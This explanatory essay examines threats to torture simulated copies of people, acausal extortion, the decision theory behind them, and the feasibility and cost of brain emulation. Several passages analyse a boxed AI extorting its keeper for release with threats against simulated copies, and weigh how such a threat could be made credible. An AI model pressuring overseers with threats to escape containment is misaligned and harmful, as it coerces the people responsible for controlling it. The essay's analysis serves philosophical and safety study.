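# Simulated copies of people as hostages, and extortion without contact

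## What a simulated hostage is, and the ideas the argument rests on

A simulated hostage is a copy or model of a person that someone runs on a computer, or threatens to run, to use its suffering as leverage. A copy is a program that reproduces a particular person's mind closely enough to think and react as that person would. Nobody has yet made such a copy of a human being. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence discuss the threat because a very powerful AI might one day be able to carry it out, and because it challenges ordinary ideas about how to choose rationally.

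The blog essay *The Hour I First Believed* retells a standard example, which it credits to Stuart Armstrong. Someone has built a superintelligent AI and shut it in a box, meaning that it can only compute and talk to its keeper. The AI says that it is running a million conscious copies of the keeper and will torture them unless the keeper lets it out. The keeper doesn't much care about copies, and says so. The AI then says that it started the copies five minutes ago and that every one of them is hearing this same conversation, so the keeper might be one of them.

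### Three forms of the threat

The AI is the threatener here, and the keeper is the target. The AI has made two different threats, which writers on the subject often conflate with a third that involves no conversation.

The AI's first threat relies on the target's concern for others. The copies are hostages, like the passengers on a hijacked plane, and the target is supposed to give in to spare them. Copies of strangers would work just as well as copies of the target, as long as the target cares what happens to them. A target who thinks programs cannot suffer, or who is callous, has nothing to fear from this threat, which is why the keeper can dismiss it.

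The AI answers the shrug by appealing to the keeper's self-interest. If a million copies and one original are all having the same experience, then on the most obvious way of counting, the keeper has one chance in 1,000,001 of being the original. Philosophers use the term self-locating uncertainty for not knowing which of several people in the same subjective state one is. Even a keeper who doesn't care about the copies has reason to worry, since the keeper may be one of them. But the AI now needs copies of this particular keeper, accurate enough that they can't tell whether they are the original. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also distinguishes the two threats, listing blackmail and the creation of "indexical uncertainty" (another name for self-locating uncertainty) as separate reasons why an AI might simulate beings that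 matter morally. Bostrom calls the harm such beings suffer inside a computer system mind crime.

In the remaining form, acausal extortion, the threatener and target never interact, and each acts only on a model of the other. *The Hour I First Believed* describes a friendly version, in which two people in separate rooms want to make a deal and each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can consult the simulation to learn whether the other would accept the deal and stick to it, so they can both keep their side without communicating. In acausal extortion, a threat replaces the deal. The target works out that some distant or future agent would punish a refusal, and gives in. The notorious example is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 argument about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help bring it about.

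An answer to one of these threats can be useless against another. Keepers who are indifferent to simulated people won't give in out of concern for them, but may still wonder whether they are copies themselves. Shutting down a boxed AI prevents it from torturing anyone afterwards, but an agent that does not exist yet cannot be shut down.

### What changes when the hostage is software

An ordinary kidnapper has to physically seize someone, usually against resistance and with the police in pursuit. To capture a simulated hostage, the threatener needs enough information to build the copy, and the person copied may never notice. Instead of food, guards and a hiding place, the copy needs hardware and electricity (how much is a separate question), and the threatener can pause it when it is not in use. A kidnapper can hold only as many prisoners as they can seize and house. With software, the labour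 goes into making the first copy, and after that the number depends on computing power, which is why the AI in the box can talk about a million copies.

A simulated hostage is harder to verify than a kidnapped person. A kidnapper can put the victim on the telephone, and the family can see that the victim is missing. When someone is copied, the original is still at home and unharmed, and a film of the copy suffering could be faked. The target also can't confirm a release. A kidnapper who takes the ransom can send the prisoner home, but a threatener who promises to stop hurting a copy or delete it can do neither and claim that it has. As long as it keeps the file, it can also make the same demand again. Software therefore makes hostages easy to multiply, but it also gives the target less reason to believe in them and less to gain by paying.

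### Extortion, trade and the default

Threats of this kind are extortion, which is harder to distinguish from trade than one would expect. Both a trader and an extortionist ask the other side for something and make it better off agreeing than refusing. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work, finds the same underlying payoff structure in both. They differ in how the outcomes compare with the default, which is what the threatener would have done with no hope of influencing the target. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while extortion threatens to make the target worse off than the default unless it complies. Carrying out the threat would usually harm the threatener too.

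A neighbour practises the trumpet every evening because she loves it. If she accepts $10 to stop at nine, that is trade, because she would have kept playing if no one had paid her. If she dislikes the trumpet and bought it only so that people would pay her to stop, that is extortion. In both cases, the family next door must either pay $10 or put up with the noise. But in the second case, they would have had silence for free if she had thought they wouldn't pay.

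*Factors of extortion scenarios* offers an example with numbers. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. They end up with the following:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Default: no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
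| Bob refuses, Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The post *extortion and trade negotiations* sets out conditions that this case meets. The threatener does best if the target gives in, which leaves the target worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than either the default or backing down. It also leaves the target worse off than the default, and this last condition rules out mere hard bargaining. If a car dealer threatens to walk away and then does, the buyer is only back where she started.

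All this assumes that people agree on the default, and often they do not. For example, someone might find a stranger drowning and demand an exorbitant sum for an easy rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* observes that if refusing to help violates none of the stranger's rights, the demand is not a threat. It is an offer, and a generous one from the stranger's point of view, if the default is what a selfish passer-by would do, but a threat to withhold a rescue that was already due if the default is what a decent person would do. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that punishing people who fail to help in an emergency is likewise technically extortion if a pure egoist would by default have walked on, though most people think such laws perfectly legitimate.

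By this test, a threatener that makes copies only to threaten someone with them is an extortionist, because it would have made none without the hope of influencing anyone. But suppose an AI is already simulating and mistreating people to study human psychology, and offers to stop if somebody compensates it for the lost research. That offer is repellent, but it counts as trade because the AI would have run the simulations anyway. The target may be unable to tell which case it is in, and the difference matters because a reputation for refusing extortion removes the motive for threats, while being known to refuse trade only loses the target good bargains.

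### Commitment

Once Bob refuses, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing. If Bob expects her to notice this, he can safely refuse. She needs a commitment, which binds her in advance to an action she may later have no reason to take. For example, she could wire the button to a timer that only his payment will stop, and show him the wiring. Schelling discusses such cases in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on threats between states, where the threat commits a country to something it might prefer not to do.

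Bob also needs assurance that paying will help. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the hacker can credibly commit to unlocking them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses that example to point out that a device that lets AI agents bind themselves to cooperate may also make their threats believable. Targets can also commit to never paying.

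### Newcomb's problem and the copy's dilemma

In acausal extortion, the extorter has no contact with the target and so cannot show it a mechanism for carrying out the threat. Whether the threat can work depends on whether one agent's choice can matter to another agent that only predicts it. Decision theorists have argued about that question for decades, using two puzzles.

The argument rests partly on Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, or left it empty if he expected her to take both, and has then gone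 away.

The other puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Two players who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. In this version, both players know that one is a copy of the other, that their rooms are identical, and that they reason identically.

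Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are best. In Newcomb's problem, the money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case, so a follower of CDT takes both. She also defects against her copy, because her choice has no effect on the copy's, and defecting pays $15 instead of $10 if the copy cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if it defects. The copy reasons the same way, so they get $1 each. Critics object that one-boxers end up richer, and defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* adds that some defenders can concede that it may be rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition beforehand, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational.

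Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Learning that one had taken only the opaque box would be excellent news, since the box would then very probably be full. The expected winnings are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and with these sums any predictor accuracy above 50.05% favours one-boxing. Against an exact copy, a follower of EDT compares $10 with $1 and cooperates, and she would still cooperate with an imperfect copy that matched her choice more than 62.5% of the time. The standard objection is that EDT treats signs as causes. If smoking were harmless, but a lesion in the arteries gave people both a taste for it and cancer, EDT as usually read would recommend not smoking, because smoking would be bad news, even though abstaining would protect nobody. Refined versions of EDT avoid this result,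 but then they also recommend two-boxing.

Logical decision theories include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. An agent who follows one chooses as if she were setting the output of every instance of her reasoning, including other agents' predictions of it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. The agent therefore doesn't consider the possibility that she takes both boxes while an accurate model of her takes one. She one-boxes, and she cooperates with her copy because the same reasoning determines both choices. EDT recommends the same choices in these two cases but not in the smoking case. The agent smokes in that case because a lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so the cancer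 doesn't depend on what that reasoning concludes.

An extortionist who predicts the target's answer before deciding whether to threaten is much like Newcomb's predictor. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that a follower of CDT gives in to a sufficiently credible threat, since refusing cannot undo a threat already made. Someone who follows EDT or a logical theory also asks whether being a person who refuses would have made the threat less likely.

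Philosophers have not settled which of these theories is right. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT and two-boxing with versions of Newcomb's problem that could arise in real life. It also suggests that functional decision theory may favour two-boxing when the predictor works only from categories of people. This matters for extortion without contact, because a threatener with only a rough idea of what sort of person the target is may not contain another instance of the target's reasoning. In that case, the analogy with the two calculators gives the target no reason to think that its choice determines the threatener's prediction.

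## Making copies of people: what it would take and what it would cost

How accurately a threatener could model its target depends on the method it uses. In whole brain emulation, someone scans the target's brain and runs a computer model of the structure the scan reveals. The other method, reconstruction, takes what a person leaves behind, such as letters, recordings and a history of choices, and works back to a mind that would have produced them.

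### Scanning a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent account of emulation. It defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs because it reproduces the brain's internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail. To make one, researchers need to fit a model to a map of how the neurons connect, called a connectome, and to recordings of the neurons at work.

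To map a brain, technicians chemically preserve it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice under a microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The process starts only after death and destroys the brain. Nobody who is alive to read a threat can therefore have been scanned this way, though a threatener using present methods might one day hold a copy of the target's dead father.

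A map also leaves out much of what neurons do. It shows which cells touch and how often, but not how strongly a contact acts or how learning changes it. In small animals, researchers can fill in some of this by recording and stimulating neurons in the living brain. In people, they have recorded about 100 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at once, using a single probe during surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording a whole human brain cell by cell will probably never be feasible. Researchers building a human emulation would then have to infer what neurons do from how they look, using rules learned from animals. This may work, because in the mouse cortex the size of a synapse (the contact between two neurons) reliably predicts its strength.

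Nobody knows which other details a faithful copy needs. It might need to include the brain's non-neuronal cells, or the hormones of the person's original body. If temperament depends on that body, an emulation in a generic virtual one might wake up as a somewhat different person. But people keep their memories and character after losing limbs and organs.

### How far emulation has come

Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Bradley and Saad (2025) note in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the whole worm, imperfectly and for a few behaviours. A researcher at MIT's McGovern Institute says a wiring diagram does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. He also wants the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole organism as it behaves.

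The fruit fly is the most advanced case. In 2024 a large collaboration finished a map of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and a group at Berkeley turned the map into a working model. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what the group measured from what it assumed. The wiring and the number of contacts came from the map. The firing threshold and the timing were the same for every neuron, because nobody could measure them cell by cell. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity still spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. The model also predicted which cells in between should trigger the same movement. Experiments on living flies confirmed some of these predictions and refuted others.

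In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks, grooms its head and feeds. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon built on the Berkeley model by linking it to a simulated body, and had not released the code for this new part. Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years.

That would be a large jump, since the biggest piece of mouse brain anyone has densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Some simulations are bigger. The one described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* ran nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But its makers worked from databases of cell types and connections, so it simulates a generic mouse cortex rather than copying a particular mouse's.

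The same goes for the one simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, which a team at Fudan University ran on 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs). Maximilian Schons, joint first author of the 2025 report, describes its shortcuts in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The team extrapolated all the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. Despite these shortcuts, after the team tuned the model to brain-scan data, its activity correlated with the real scans at 0.75 across the cortex. Evidently a model can match coarse measurements of a brain even when its wiring is mostly guesswork. Researchers have mapped the real wiring of only about one cubic millimetre of human brain, less than a millionth of the whole. At the last count, reviewers had fully checked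 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample.

Schons finds it plausible that people reading him today will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar date and expects success eventually. But Bradley and Saad write that fine-grained human emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever, though AI could speed up the work. A new project at Stanford aims to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of data that scientists have yet to collect. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about whether the project is feasible or useful.

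### Rebuilding a person from records

Language models can already do a shallow version of reconstruction, which doesn't require scanning a dead person's brain. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model then answered a standard social survey in each person's place. It predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

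Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported weaker results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. Across 19 studies, the correlation between people's answers and their digital twins' answers averaged only about 0.2. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of measure. A model can score well on a survey by predicting what similar people tend to say, but a correlation measures how well it captures the differences between individuals, which a copy of a particular person has to get right.

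Even perfect scores would not mean that anyone had run a person. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model that has learned someone's style and opinions from their diary. Asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or find that it was missing. The model has learned what the writer puts on paper, and many different brains could have written the same diary.

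A threatener who only wants to predict what the target will do may need nothing better than this kind of imitation. But a hostage has to be someone who suffers, and a program can produce a convincing plea for mercy without anyone suffering, just as a novelist can write one for a character. The difference between imitating suffering and causing it may become less clear as imitations improve. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) considers a digital mind that plays a suffering character as a method actor would, and might model the character in such detail that the model itself suffers. Nobody knows how good an imitation would have to be before that happened.

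### What an hour of a copy's life would cost

Once someone has a working copy, the cost of running it depends on how much computation it takes to simulate a brain, and estimates of that differ enormously.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) starts from the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If working out the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

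These figures are for a machine that can do whatever a brain can do, though not necessarily in the same way. A copy of a particular person presumably must work the way that person's brain does, at least down to some level of detail, which raises the number. If the computer updates every synapse once a millisecond, instead of only when a signal arrives, the count starts at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. Carlsmith also mentions detailed models of single neurons that would imply about 10²¹ for the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, covered levels of detail that would require from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the requirement is still radically uncertain.

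The 2025 report gives the theoretical speed of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as just over 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. Cloud companies rent out an H100 for a few dollars an hour, taken here as $3. The price of one subjective hour is therefore the number of operations per second needed to simulate the brain, divided by 10¹⁵ and multiplied by $3. The last column applies the same calculation to Armstrong's example of a boxed AI that claimed to have been running a million copies of its keeper for five minutes.

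| Operations per second | Basis | Chips per copy | One subjective hour | A million copies for five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the signal count | 0.01 | $0.03 | $2,500 |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough | 1 | $3 | $250,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the signal count | 100 | $300 | $25 million |
| 10²¹ | Under 10% chance of needing more | 1 million | $3 million | $250 billion |
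| 10³⁰ | Top of the 2008 range | 10¹⁵ | $3 quadrillion | $250 quintillion |

So the AI's threat might cost as much as a house, or more than most governments spend in a year. In the bottom row, running one copy for one hour would cost more than twenty years of the world's economic output. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, which lowers the cost in every row together but doesn't narrow the spread.

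The table also leaves out the time chips spend idle, which in practice is substantial because they often wait for data. The Fudan simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, so simulating one hour on its 14,012 chips would take 0.9 to 1.7 million chip-hours. Those chips are older and weaker than an H100, but even at 50 cents per chip-hour, the simulation would cost roughly $460,000 to $830,000, for a model with too few synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks. They also say that software that computes only when a neuron fires could cut the work by a few orders of magnitude.

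Their cost estimates leave out long-term changes in the synapses, so an emulation built to those specifications could not form new memories. It would be like a patient with severe amnesia, and so a poor stand-in for someone who is supposed to live through a long captivity.

A copy could run faster than a human brain. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Up to a point, hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, so the cost of a subjective hour hardly changes. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective year would take under nine hours and, on the 10¹⁵ estimate, cost about $26,000.

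### The first copy and the next one

These are the costs of running a copy that already exists. Making the first one is far more expensive. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats scanning a brain and working out how its parts function as largely independent problems. Scientists have to solve the second problem only once for everyone, but each new person adds the expense of another scan.

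The scan alone would cost $8.6 trillion for a human brain at about $100 per neuron, the price reached in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030 and gives a budget of $100 billion for a whole human connectome. Raw images of one brain at the necessary resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, though compression can shrink them by a factor of 128. By comparison, the world had roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025.

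Forecasts of these costs have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a mouse connectome to take up to 17 years, with human proofreading alone costing $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough, thanks to better microscopy, coloured protein labels that tell neurons apart, and an AI system that does much of the proofreading.

Then someone has to get the model to work. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that assembles an emulation, "Emma", from the scans of thousands of volunteers. Her processing is badly disordered at first, and it takes the equivalent of several million years of brain activity to reach something like dreaming or psychosis. After roughly another million years' worth of trial and error, she thinks coherently. Emma is an average of many people, and in the story, copying one particular person remains a large technical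 leap beyond her. If the first human emulation is like Emma, as it may well be, it would be no use to a threatener who needs the target's own mind.

Once one copy of a person exists, making a second costs almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone with the hardware to run a piece of software can reproduce it exactly, quickly and easily. If the first copy of someone costs $100 billion and its owner runs a million of them, the initial outlay is $100,000 per copy, and less as the number grows.

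A threatener might also avoid the initial expense by stealing an existing scan. This could happen if people had emulations made of themselves for their own reasons and the scans were kept on disk. Bostrom and Shulman remark that with digital minds, software piracy can amount to kidnapping.

### Would the copy be conscious?

A simulated copy of a person can be a hostage only if it can feel pain. Bostrom and Shulman hold that consciousness depends on the right computational structures and processes, regardless of the material that carries them out, a view philosophers call substrate independence. They conclude that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, though they present these and their other propositions as tentative.

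The argument behind this view comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about how things feel. If the finished silicon brain has no experiences, then either the person's experiences vanished all at once, when one neuron among billions was replaced, or they faded gradually while the person went on sincerely reporting that everything was as vivid as before. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. An opponent can answer that the story begs the question by assuming that a chip can replace everything that matters about a neuron.

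John Searle is the best-known opponent of the view that a simulated brain could feel pain. He argues that a program only manipulates symbols, and that minds come from the biological powers of brains. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, and he thinks that simulating a brain in agony likewise hurts nobody. But a simulated calculator really does add. The disagreement is over whether simulating pain produces real pain, as simulating addition produces real addition, and neither side has proposed an experiment that would settle it.

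Ned Block objects to inferring thought from behaviour alone. He describes a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation and looks up the next one. It would talk like a person without thinking. This is a serious problem for the view that a convincing chatbot must be conscious, and so for copies that an AI reconstructs from records. The objection is much weaker against emulation, which aims to reproduce the process that leads to the words.

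Integrated information theory more directly challenges the idea that emulations would be conscious. It ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect in the hardware, so an ordinary computer could run a perfect emulation and have almost no experience. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows consciousness to be independent of everything a mind does. They think a good theory should help explain why people talk about being conscious. This is a reasonable demand, but it will not persuade someone who already believes that such talk and experience can occur independently.

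Bostrom and Shulman say that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. But a target who thinks exact duplicates add nothing would count a million identical torments as one, so the AI in the box would gain little by making more copies, at least as an appeal to sympathy.

The threat can influence targets who have not settled any of these questions. Bradley and Saad hold that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests. Someone who accepts that standard and thinks Searle is only probably right still has a reason to care what happens to the copies.

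### The missing-information objection

Armstrong's boxed AI talks to its keeper through a text link. Critics of the example object that a text conversation could not contain enough information to rebuild a mind, however intelligent the AI is, because intelligence helps it draw conclusions from data but cannot supply missing data.

A rough calculation suggests that a person's words give an AI too little information to copy their brain. English text carries about one bit of information per letter, so a five-minute conversation of a thousand words gives the AI about 5,000 bits. A very prolific writer who left ten million words would give it about 50 million. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, and if each held a single bit of personal information, the writer's collected works would fall short by a factor of two million.

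Most of those bits may not be personal, because human brains are built alike. An AI that understood brains in general would need to learn only how this keeper differs from other people. Much of the fine wiring may also be noise that doesn't affect who someone is. This narrows the gap by an unknown amount but can't close it, because people don't share the same memories. If the keeper never mentions a childhood dog, for example, the AI has no way to know about it.

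The AI has computing power to spare, but too many possible keepers fit the conversation so far for it to find the right one by guessing. If the text leaves open just 100 independent yes-or-no facts about the keeper, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and running a million copies would cover a negligible share of them.

A better reply is that the AI may not need the keeper's real memories. A copy with an invented childhood would have nothing to compare it with, so it would feel just as sure of its past. The copy would be inaccurate and might not react as the keeper would, but it could sit in the same room, read the same words on the screen and believe it was the original. More data about the keeper would not settle whether the real keeper should worry about such a copy, because that is a question about self-locating uncertainty.

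Another reply is that the AI could make the copies after it got out of the box, by collecting everything ever recorded about the keeper and eventually scanning the keeper's brain. That may be true, but the AI has then given up its claim to have started the copies five minutes ago, and the keeper can prevent the copying by leaving the box shut.

None of this protects a keeper who cares about other people, since the AI can threaten strangers or people it has made up. The objection is strongest against copies of people who died long ago and whose brains nobody preserved, because even a very powerful future AI would have only records to work from.

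## Why cheap hostages give leverage, and over whom

Even for someone who can hurt copies of people, whether a threat is worthwhile depends on how likely the target is to give in and what the threatener would lose if the target refused.

### When a threat pays

Alice's button, in the earlier example, would cost her $500 and Bob $10,000, and she wants $1,000 for leaving it alone. Suppose she isn't bluffing and will press it if he refuses. Let G be what she gains if he pays, C what she loses by pressing the button, and p the probability that he pays. On average the threat earns her pG and costs her (1 − p)C, so it is worth making when pG > (1 − p)C. That rearranges to

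p > C / (G + C).

If G is $1,000 and C is $500, Alice should threaten Bob if she thinks the chance he will pay is better than one in three.

The example comes from Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk of suffering on a vast scale. His *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* compares G with C directly. In the example, the ratio of G to C is 2, so one payment covers the cost of punishing two people who refuse. If the button cost Alice $5,000, the ratio would be 0.2 and she would need an 83% chance of payment to break even.

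Bob can make it more expensive for Alice to carry out her threat by retaliating. In Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in return, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500, so the threat is worth making only if he is at least 71% likely to pay.

The table applies the same formula to cheap hostages, keeping the demand at $1,000. It includes the earlier estimates of the cost of running a copy for one subjective hour, which depend on how many operations per second the copy needs.

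| What the threatener must carry out if refused | Cost | Chance of payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hurting a nearly free hostage | $1 | 0.1% |
| One copy for an hour, at 10¹⁵ operations a second | $3 | 0.3% |
| One copy for an hour, at 10¹⁷ | $300 | 23% |
| Alice's button | $500 | 33% |
| Alice's button, if Bob retaliates | $2,500 | 71% |
| One copy for an hour, at 10²¹ | $3 million | 99.97% |

If a hostage costs $1 and the ransom is $1,000, one payment covers a thousand refusals, so a threatener could send demands in bulk, as spammers do. Suppose it sends its demand to 10,000 people and 1% of them pay. It collects $100,000, spends $9,900 on tormenting 9,900 copies, and makes more than $90,000. More hostages may also be tormented this way. Alice has to choose targets who will probably pay, or at least often do, and she doesn't need to press the button when they pay. A threatener with nearly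 free hostages can make a profit even if almost everyone refuses and it torments a copy for each refusal.

The formula leaves out anything the threatener spends before the target answers. If the threatener spends M, the threat is profitable only when p > (C + M) / (G + C). If a $1 hostage took $500 to prepare, the threatener would need a 50% chance of payment. Mapping the first human brain might cost $100 billion, so nobody would do it to extract $1,000. The figures at the top of the table apply to a threatener that already has the copy or can spread the initial cost over many threats. A threatener that wants something worth far more than money, such as an AI that wants its freedom, could also bear the expense.

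Cheap hostages also don't reduce the threatener's losses from retaliation. If hurting the hostage costs Alice $1 but Bob can still destroy $2,000 of her money, she stands to lose $2,001 and needs a 67% chance of payment. So once hostages cost almost nothing, the main deterrent is what other people will do to the threatener afterwards. The keeper of a boxed AI may be able to destroy it, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* concludes that a threat clearly fails in that case. But it also notes that someone might later build another version of the same AI, and the AI could claim that this successor will carry out the threat.

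### The target's side, and everyone else's

Paying costs Bob $1,000 for certain, and refusing costs him $10,000 if Alice presses the button, so he does better to pay if he thinks the chance that she will press it is above 10%. That threshold would fall to 0.1% if she asked for only $10, and rise to 90% if she asked for $9,000.

Baumann turns this into three rough conditions for a workable threat. The threatener should stand to gain more than it risks. Paying should cost the target less than the further loss from refusing, which for Bob means $1,000 against $9,000. And the threat should hurt the target more than the threatener, as Alice's button does by causing Bob twenty times as much damage as it causes her.

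A threat that badly fails one of these conditions is unlikely to work, even if it meets the others. During the Cold War, each superpower could have done the other enormous harm, but neither could sensibly demand money by threatening a nuclear strike, because it would have lost too much if the other retaliated. Bob's counterthreat works the same way. Alice's button still does 4.4 times as much damage to him as to her, but she now stands to gain only $1,000 and lose $2,500.

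A simulated hostage can easily meet all three conditions if the target cares about it and can't retaliate. Suppose someone would give up $10,000 to spare a copy an hour of agony that costs the threatener $3 to inflict. The harm to the target is then over 3,000 times the threatener's cost, and a demand for a few hundred dollars would seem small compared with that harm.

Other people also observe real threats. If Bob pays, they learn that he pays, so his true loss may be much more than $1,000. Carrying out the threat could help or hurt Alice's reputation. It makes her next threat more believable, and the mafia may gain respect this way, but it also gives people reason to stop doing business with her. Baumann expects the effect on reputation to hurt threateners more often than it helps them, but isn't sure.

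Several threateners might target the same person or group, each threatening something worse than the others. The target can't satisfy all of them, so some may carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively thinks such "threat auctions" work badly for the threateners, because a target facing endless demands has more reason to refuse every one. But software makes these auctions easier to start. A kidnapped person can be in only one place, while ten threateners could each hold a copy of the same person, and giving in to one wouldn't protect the copies held by the other nine.

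Threateners also have an easier time targeting values that few people share, since nobody else will join in punishing them. Hurting copies of human beings would outrage many people, some of them powerful. But if a threatener makes its demand of all of them at once, each can hope that someone else will give in. This makes giving in less attractive, particularly since the threatener may still hurt the hostages if others refuse.

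Potential targets can prepare by agreeing to defend each other, hiding what they care about most, or keeping their wealth in forms that a threatener can't use. Baumann gives the example of a doctorate. Alice might have a button that wipes it from Bob's memory, but she can't make him give it to her. Most people gain if extortion becomes harder, but each would rather leave the work to somebody else. Societies deal with part of that problem by making extortion a crime.

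### Why caring makes an agent vulnerable

In 2010, readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, were discussing Armstrong's boxed AI. Wei Dai, who had devised updateless decision theory, pointed out a more general problem. Someone could threaten to torture simulated people in order to extort an AI that cares about people. The same threat would not work on a paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

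This is a serious problem because a threatener with a computer can create new victims and make them suffer. The threatener can thus make the world worse by a humane AI's standards without touching anything that AI owns, and can keep making it worse by adding victims.

Threatening a paperclip maximiser is different, because to leave it with fewer paperclips than it would otherwise have had, an opponent has to destroy existing ones or prevent it from making more, which probably means attacking it. One participant in the discussion considered an opponent who makes new paperclips and threatens to melt them. If the maximiser counts only the paperclips left at the end, this leaves it no worse off than if they had never been made. If it values every second that a paperclip exists, it might even feign panic to encourage the opponent to make more. Something like a torture threat could work only if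 the maximiser considered some things worse than nothing. Bent paperclips might be, if it found them too damaged to count but too much like paperclips to melt down.

Another participant replied that the maximiser is vulnerable too, because one can threaten not to make a paperclip. But that threat only works on an agent that would otherwise have got the paperclip. If a humane AI would never have made any, offering to make some in return for sparing people is trade. Wei Dai therefore measured each side's losses from the default. By that measure, the hostile AI can inflict much larger losses than the humane one can, as if one side in a negotiation held a hundred hostages and the other held one.

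The critic answered that these losses can't be compared, because there is no exchange rate between suffering and paperclips. This objection is fair and also applies to Baumann's third condition. Dividing the harm to Bob by the cost to Alice makes sense because both are in dollars. When two agents want entirely different things, the ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

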